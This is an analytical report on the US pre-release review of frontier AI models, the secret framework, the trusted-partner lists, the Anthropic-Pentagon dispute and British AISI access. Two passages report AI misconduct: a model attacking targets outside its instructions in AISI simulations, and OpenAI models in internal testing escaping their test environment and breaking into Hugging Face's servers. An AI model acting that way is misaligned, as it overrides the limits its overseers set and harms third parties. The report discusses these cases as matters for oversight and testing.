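Few figures have been reported for the harm the recall did to customers, and none is a sum of money. Anthropic said the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so that is probably the number of people who could have used it. Customers lost it for 19 days but kept Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most of them lost only what Fable 5 did better than the next best model.

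A few firms said the difference mattered a great deal. Legion is American, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argues that a company can't win back ground lost during a suspension. A plaintiff who wants an urgent court order has to show irreparable harm, so this wording is weak evidence of how much harm Legion suffered. The complaint is better evidence of how quickly a business can come to depend on a model that nobody could buy two weeks earlier.

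The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, whatever their job, from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days, so it covered in-house use as well as customers. Other employers had to think about sorting their staff by nationality too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which foreign nationals had access to the models, even through an internal tool that passed requests to Claude automatically.

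Organisations outside the United States waited longest for Mythos 5, because the 26 June list contained only American institutions. AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

The think tank CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The harm to defenders is easy to believe, since they were the only outsiders who had Mythos 5. The gain for Chinese companies is harder to establish without figures on how many customers switched to them and did not return after 1 July.

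## The US framework for reviewing models and choosing trusted partners

Ten days before the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary review. Developers would give the government their most capable models before release and agree with officials on which outsiders would get them next. The agencies finished the rules by 1 August, but the White House has kept them secret.

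### Ninety days in May, thirty in June

Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. A draft leaked the next day.

Accounts of the draft order differ. The Next Web described a mandatory review lasting 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reported that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. BGR found two notable changes in the signed version: the period was shorter, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials consulted. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the leaked and signed texts nearly identical. BGR and Pompilio are unlikely to have both missed a switch from mandatory to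 voluntary review. Unless The Next Web was describing an earlier version, the review was probably voluntary in the draft too, and the industry won a shorter period.

That time was valuable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A 90-day review ending that day would have begun on 5 June, three weeks before OpenAI previewed its previous model, GPT-5.6. If open-weight models trail closed ones by as little as four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, a 90-day review would use up about three-quarters of a closed model's lead. But a shorter review gives weaker evidence, since tests lasting a few days miss abilities that longer ones reveal.

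### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build the system. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

Clause (a) directs them to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tasks for comparing models) of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order has no equivalent for biology, and its benchmark measures capabilities rather than behavior. A model that attacked targets outside its instructions, as Astra did in AISI's simulations, would be covered only if its cyber capabilities also exceeded the threshold.

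The NSA's director decides which models pass, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The clause doesn't mention NIST, so CAISI, its testing centre, has no guaranteed part in the decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian regulator. A reasonable argument for this choice is that the NSA breaks into networks itself, so it knows which abilities are dangerous and can compare a model with tools that nobody else may see. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that hacks well, unlike a standards body.

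Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, which they need to do because the threshold is secret. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which makes the government the first trusted partner. They can also work with officials to choose the other partners, in order to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

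The clause sets no criteria for partners, no limit on their number and no length for their head start. It also doesn't specify what happens if reviewers find something alarming on day 29. In the invented timetable for the model Heron, the order would explain the 30 days between the agencies' first use and the partners', and why officials had a say in choosing the forty partners. The developer would still decide how long to wait before general release, which for Heron was another six weeks.

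Clause (c) bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Developers wanted that assurance, but it covers only Section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The June directive to Anthropic therefore didn't breach the order's wording, though it fitted the spirit badly. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that a party could enforce in court, so a company that officials leave off the partner list can't sue under it.

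Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This could extend access beyond a short list of favoured firms.

### What is in the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But they and Meta hadn't seen the final details when officials called them in the next day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

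Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at those meetings on 4 August, who described the rules to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, as described to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
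| Open models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Government access | Up to 30 days, with "appropriate" protections | Limits on which staff may use a model, high-security storage, detailed logs of who does |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Trusted partners | Developers and government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

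Logs and limits on staff are a sensible response to the fear that officials will use a model casually or leak it. They don't address whether an agency with permission may use the model for its own operations. If the storage rule means that agencies store the models themselves, they hold copies of the weights, which a developer can't take back. But "stored" may only be a loose description of secure access.

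Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. The results then better reflect the released product, but the review delays a nearly finished model.

The exemption for open models is better sourced than most of the other reported details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributed it to people familiar with the meeting. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang is a prominent advocate of open models, sent staff to the meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Huang had seen Trump and Lutnick the week before, but not that he had asked for the exemption.

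Part of the reason may be practical, since nobody can stage the release of a model that anyone can download. Testers could still examine an open model before publication, but the exemption forgoes that review. The loss is small as long as closed models reach each new level of ability first, because defenders will already have had a closed model of similar strength for some months. If an open model became the best at hacking, defenders would get it on the same day as attackers, and the government would not have reviewed it.

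### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It was due within 30 days, by 2 July. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

The order uses the word "deconflict" for part of this job, and Anthropic's experience shows why it is needed. If five trusted partners scan the same open-source program and find the same flaw, its volunteer maintainers receive five reports and have to work out that they describe one problem, while nobody has checked a less well-known program that hospitals depend on. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, check that flaws are real, merge duplicate reports, put the most dangerous flaws first and help distribute the fixes. Helping to distribute fixes may matter most, since repair was the slow step in Project Glasswing.

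It is unclear whether Gold Eagle does this well. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, is suing for the records, and its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a press release that said the clearinghouse had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws. The announcement named no participating company, no terms and no legal basis. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to thieves. The order gives the NSA, which has offensive uses for such flaws, a consulting role in setting up the body that keeps the list.

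The clearinghouse also depends on a law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. It lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. At the launch, a senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill that left them out. A company's lawyers would hesitate to share details of its worst flaws when the protection might end within weeks.

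### Who approves the partners

In the week of the launch, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would not only sort flaws but also act as a central government body with authority over which partners get access to new models, citing one person familiar with the matter (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* took this to mean that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had run their own partner schemes, would now need explicit government approval for their lists. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases".

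Both accounts can be literally true, because the denial is about releases and the report was about lists of partners. A government could let a company release a model publicly whenever it liked and still decide which customers got it first.

The best evidence on this point came from the government three months later. Protect Democracy had requested records about the framework, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director sent it an index of the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index. Of the 30 records, 28 were messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before release. All 28 were emails except one Commerce Department letter. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted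 to the cyber director's office.

This supports the substance of CNBC's report, though not its claim about Gold Eagle's role. It also fits what OpenAI's chief executive said in June, that officials were "approving access customer by customer". The records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed and continued afterwards. The index doesn't show how many organisations they cleared, whether they ever turned one down, or which models were involved. If officials approved every organisation a company proposed, the process was closer to registration than to selection.

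The index also suggests how a firm becomes a trusted partner. The developer seems to start the process by submitting its customers to the government. If that is the only route, a rural hospital that has never bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot get onto the list, despite what Section 2 of the order says about rural hospitals. The Information described companies seeking membership that nobody outside the administration could explain to them. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI publish the requirements for each tier of the vetted schemes they run themselves.

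### The fight over seven pages

The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, according to the government's index. The effort to keep such a short document private seems a little strange.

The order had classified only the benchmark and its threshold. When the White House first explained why the framework was private, the official who confirmed its completion told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Many firms were left to guess at the contents, and Semafor observed that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about joining a scheme they couldn't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

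The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also complained that outsiders would not learn things such as the criteria for evaluations and the reasoning behind their results. Developers usually learn from each other's failures, but when the process is hidden, companies excluded from it can't tell what an earlier model did wrong.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

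They made three main arguments. First, the process lets the government see a powerful technology first and, in their view, gives it the power to deny or restrict that technology for everyone else, so the public should be able to see how officials use that power. Second, members of Congress were working on AI legislation and needed to know what the executive branch was already doing. Third, a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them and make regulatory capture more likely.

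The argument about Congress is the hardest to answer, because legislators can't sensibly decide whether to write a review process into law while the existing one is hidden from them. Protect Democracy raised the same problem for California, whose legislature was voting on AI standards at the end of its session without having seen the federal rules. The argument about small firms is sound for makers of closed models, which can't tell how close they are to being covered, and for firms that want to be partners. It is weaker for open-source developers, whom the framework reportedly exempts, although they would like to be certain of the exemption.

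Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for documents, and sued on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group argued that the executive branch was choosing winners without any apparent authority from Congress. Writing on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued more bluntly that this administration had used its powers to reward and punish companies before and hadn't earned blind trust.

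The complaint also compares the government unfavorably with the companies it reviews. In July, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and two outside groups it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Nobody outside the process can check whether the federal review tests for this kind of escape. The order alone does not require this, because the benchmark measures cyber ability.

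In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government still withheld everything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. Among other grounds, it withheld the framework under the national security exemption, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That exemption protects classified information, but in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Either someone has classified it since, or one of the two statements was wrong. The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberations, which fits poorly because officials had already gone over the rules with a group of companies.

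It has a better case for hiding the partner lists. A developer's customer list is a trade secret, and thieves could use the names of organisations holding a strong hacking model to choose targets. Unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos in April. These are reasons to redact the names, but they don't justify hiding the criteria officials use to choose partners.

As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on these exemptions. The government's last known position, from 30 October, was that it would release none of the 60 pages. As far as the public record shows, the framework was still unpublished four months after the agencies finished it.

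### Is it a licence?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to sell its product, and an official can refuse it. Executive Order 14409 forbids interpreting the order as creating such a system. Protect Democracy's complaint nonetheless describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime". A legally voluntary scheme can still work like a licence if refusing to take part would do a company too much harm.

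A fair amount of evidence supports that reading. In June, Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without any legal order. The head of the export control office then reminded companies that he had tools to deal with developers who ignored the order's pathway. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) calls the combination of the review framework and Gold Eagle a de facto gate.

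However, Anthropic and OpenAI have released new flagship models in quick succession since the framework took shape. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 between September and November, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and suffered for it. That is weak reassurance, since it may only mean that nobody has dared to refuse, but a review process that allows releases this often is a light burden on the largest firms.

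How close the scheme comes to licensing probably differs for developers and their customers. The ban on mandatory licensing means developers don't need a formal permit, but they face strong pressure, backed by export powers that the government has already used once. For a company that wants early access to a covered model, the scheme is much closer to a licence, because the company has to be on a list that officials clear. Yet it doesn't get the published criteria, reasons for refusal or way to appeal that licence applicants normally get, and the order gives rejected customers no enforceable rights.

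Publishing the seven pages would fix only part of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, starts from the principle that high-stakes AI outputs shouldn't be accepted on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. Applied to the review, that principle would require that someone outside the agencies and the companies be able to check a result, for instance by rerunning an unclassified version of the tests or auditing a sample of partner decisions. Both seem possible. Inspectors or members of Congress with security clearances could examine even the classified parts.

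### The accord and its deadlines

The administration added a second voluntary scheme on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

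The administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and the NSA's director designates covered models, so intelligence officials now have leading roles in both schemes.

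The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which the White House then published. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff watching over the safety of its models; an outside auditor under contract; an announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
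| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls; if possible, a first check on compliance by an independent committee of its board |

None of these commitments concerns early access or specifies how long the government may hold a model, how officials pick trusted partners, or whether anyone will publish the framework. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding" but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. Faisal noted that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

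The auditors could still change who sees models first. An auditor needs to use a model to judge whether it is safe, preferably before release and with some of its safeguards off, so by January six companies may each have a new kind of outside tester. How useful these testers are depends on terms that the published dates leave out. The companies must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also decide which version of the model to show it.

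## Military and intelligence agencies as early users

Officials who review a model before release want to learn what it can do, but military and intelligence agencies also want to keep using it, for work that ranges from planning supplies to breaking into foreign networks. Analysts can't send secret files to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a classified network, where the developer can't see their questions. Agencies also ask for versions that refuse fewer requests for help with hacking and spying, because those are part of their work.

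### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's award had come a month earlier and that the total would reach $800 million only if the department exercised every option. The companies could therefore receive much less.

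The department said it wanted to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself. Anthropic's two-year contract covered fitting AI into work across the department. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI also put its products on sale to every federal agency. None of this required getting a new model before other customers.

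### What a government version changes

Claude's government version is the best documented, because Anthropic and the Defense Department went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

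Ordinary Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, safeguards detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Both bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

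Agencies want such versions because the commercial model can refuse their prompts, as Claude did in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using it. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

Military users can face fewer restrictions on a model and still get it later than ordinary customers. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the military uses it, a delay that ordinary customers don't face. The department's own chat portal, GenAI.mil, is for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent,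 2026). By then the public had been using ChatGPT for almost four years.

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one official who pays for Claude at home said 20 minutes of using it there produced as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with most military staff getting frontier models later than the public does.

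The clearest exception before the June executive order was Claude Mythos Preview, which several agencies had in April 2026, when the public couldn't buy it. By then the Defense Department had been trying for weeks to drop Anthropic as a supplier.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract.

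Anthropic banned the use of Claude for autonomous killing because it thought the model wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. It banned the use of Claude for surveillance because, it said, the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. A rule written when a person had to read each file limits very little once a model can read all of them, so a promise to obey the law would not have settled Anthropic's concern.

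The department's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. It also found the two bans hard to define, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would sound to a commander like asking a company's permission in the middle of a battle. The department's case is most persuasive on this point.

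On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

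Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

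The formal designation followed in early March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. The memo was dated 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

The lawsuits were about whether the department could label Anthropic a security risk and punish it through its other customers. Nobody disputed that the department could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

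The department had relied on two statutes, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the first designation that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system.

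The technical evidence went against Michael's memo. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or switch it off. To update it, the company has to train a replacement. By the end, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model and was arguing mainly that it could not trust Anthropic.

The second statute sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which was far more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas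 wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had said at a hearing in May that the department would need a new model within months, so it didn't much matter whether Anthropic could tamper with the one already installed. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

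Katsas's point is a better response to the California evidence than Michael's memo was. The department tests each new model before using it, but a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model hasn't been sabotaged. But any developer could exploit this weakness, so the designation makes sense only if Anthropic was more likely than others to do so. The evidence for that is thin, and a company planning secret sabotage would have little reason to fight publicly over the wording of its contract.

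On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, on their own behalf.

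By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

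### Who had Mythos while the dispute ran

Before any outsider could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave some of those agencies access. The table draws on the California order, two Axios reports, *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) and *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and a Reuters story by Stone (2026).

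| Body | What it reportedly had | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The model, for a purpose not then known | 19 April |
| British counterparts of the NSA | Access through AISI | 19 April |
| CAISI | The model, for testing | 21 April |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | A briefing but no access | 21 April |
| NASA | The model, in early use | April |
| Defense Department | The model, to find and repair flaws across the government | 12 May |

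The first and last rows are remarkable because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was telling judges that Anthropic's products endangered national security while its own staff used the most powerful of them. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* reports that Michael explained this by calling Mythos a "separate national security moment", a matter for the whole government that did not change Anthropic's status as a risk. That reasonably explains why the department wanted the model, but it is much harder to reconcile with a real fear that the supplier might poison its software.

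CISA's absence is odd too. Anthropic had restricted the model to favour defenders, yet the NSA, which also attacks networks, got it before CISA, which helps American companies and local governments defend themselves. Axios could not establish whether turmoil and cuts at CISA had slowed the agency down.

In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Sources told the paper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini (2026) noted in a summary of the report, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the tools.

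If the report is right, the agency had the model on much freer terms than the banks and software makers in Project Glasswing, which had to use it for defence. Anthropic had fought with the department over two limits, not over whether to help the military. The agency's terms would not conflict with those limits, since the company's policy for government users already allowed offensive hacking.

The public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, which was more restricted than the NSA's model, about seven weeks after Axios reported the NSA's access.

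The British arrangement is less well documented. Britain's intelligence agencies said they got Mythos through AISI, a body set up to test models. This is not surprising, given AISI's close ties to GCHQ, but it means a developer that gives AISI a model for testing can't assume that only testers will see it. There is no public account of what the agencies did with Mythos.

### The rivals, and who needed whom

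OpenAI was the first company to benefit from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, announcing a deal to supply the department on the same day, 27 February. The deal's terms are disputed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed its reported safety protections as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. In May the department struck AI deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others. In August ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil alongside Gemini, but Claude, which had been due to join them, was not.

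Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude, including all the work on Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir. He said its users liked the newer ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster, though he had an interest in defending the switch. He also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model.

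He expected to finish by the end of the month. The department had given its staff 180 days from 5 March, so it missed its own deadline of 1 September. Even with an order from the president and several companies eager to replace Anthropic, the world's richest military needed more than six months to stop using its product, which is a fair measure of the power Anthropic had over its customer. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Michael had described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was.

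The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from its ability to drive away the company's other customers. Investors valued Anthropic in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could bear losing a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. But it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because defence contractors and other customers would leave too. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on its own, but it needed the courts to stop the Pentagon from scaring off those customers.

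Then Mythos made Anthropic hard to do without again. In mid-April, while the lawsuits were under way, White House officials were discussing how agencies could get the model. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Defense Department wanted Anthropic's models. Another accused the company of using fear of its "cyber weapon" to win friends in government, and conceded that the tactic was working.

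That advantage shrank as rivals caught up, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 coming close to Mythos in AISI's tests. The June export order ended with Anthropic promising chosen agencies more early access to its models. The government therefore finished the year with a stronger claim to see those models first than it had before the quarrel, even though one of its largest departments refused to buy them. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost the military's classified work to companies that, by Hegseth's account, had never raised such concerns.

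A developer's bargaining position is strongest just before it hands over a new model. Once the model is running on a classified network, the developer can't monitor or withdraw it, and depends on the customer to honour the usage policy in the contract. The developer regains leverage when the customer wants its next model, unless the customer can easily switch to another supplier.

US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, is building systems that can swap one model for another regardless of who made them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the systems should work even if operators wanted an open-source model made in China. Such a model would probably be some months behind the best American ones, and the command would have to worry about what its makers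 had put into it, but no supplier could stop the command from using it.

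## Other governments: Britain told to wait, and the European Union's legal powers

In April 2026 Britain's intelligence agencies could use Claude Mythos Preview because AISI, the government's testing institute, had it. Five months later AISI was waiting for new American models. Companies were willing to work with AISI, but Britain had no law that could make them do so. The European Union (EU) has had such a law in force since August, yet its cybersecurity agency still had to negotiate for months to get a Mythos model.

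### Forty days in the autumn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 beforehand, although comparable American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times said this was the first time AISI had not received a major model before launch. Jones quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad.

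AISI's staff could still use Fable 5.1 like any other member of the public, but they lacked the version that refuses less.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that on 9 September a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. The Astra system card supports the second claim, as it included AISI's results when OpenAI released the model. In private, officials were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a British fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

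On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

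Accounts of the request differ on how long AISI had to wait. Politico reported that the wait ended when the American tests did, so AISI could still have tested a model before its public release. The Reuters story in The Straits Times says the companies were not to share models with AISI before release. The difference may be small in practice, because Executive Order 14409 gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before any other trusted partner gets it. A company eager to launch after that would have little reason to wait for AISI to run its own tests.

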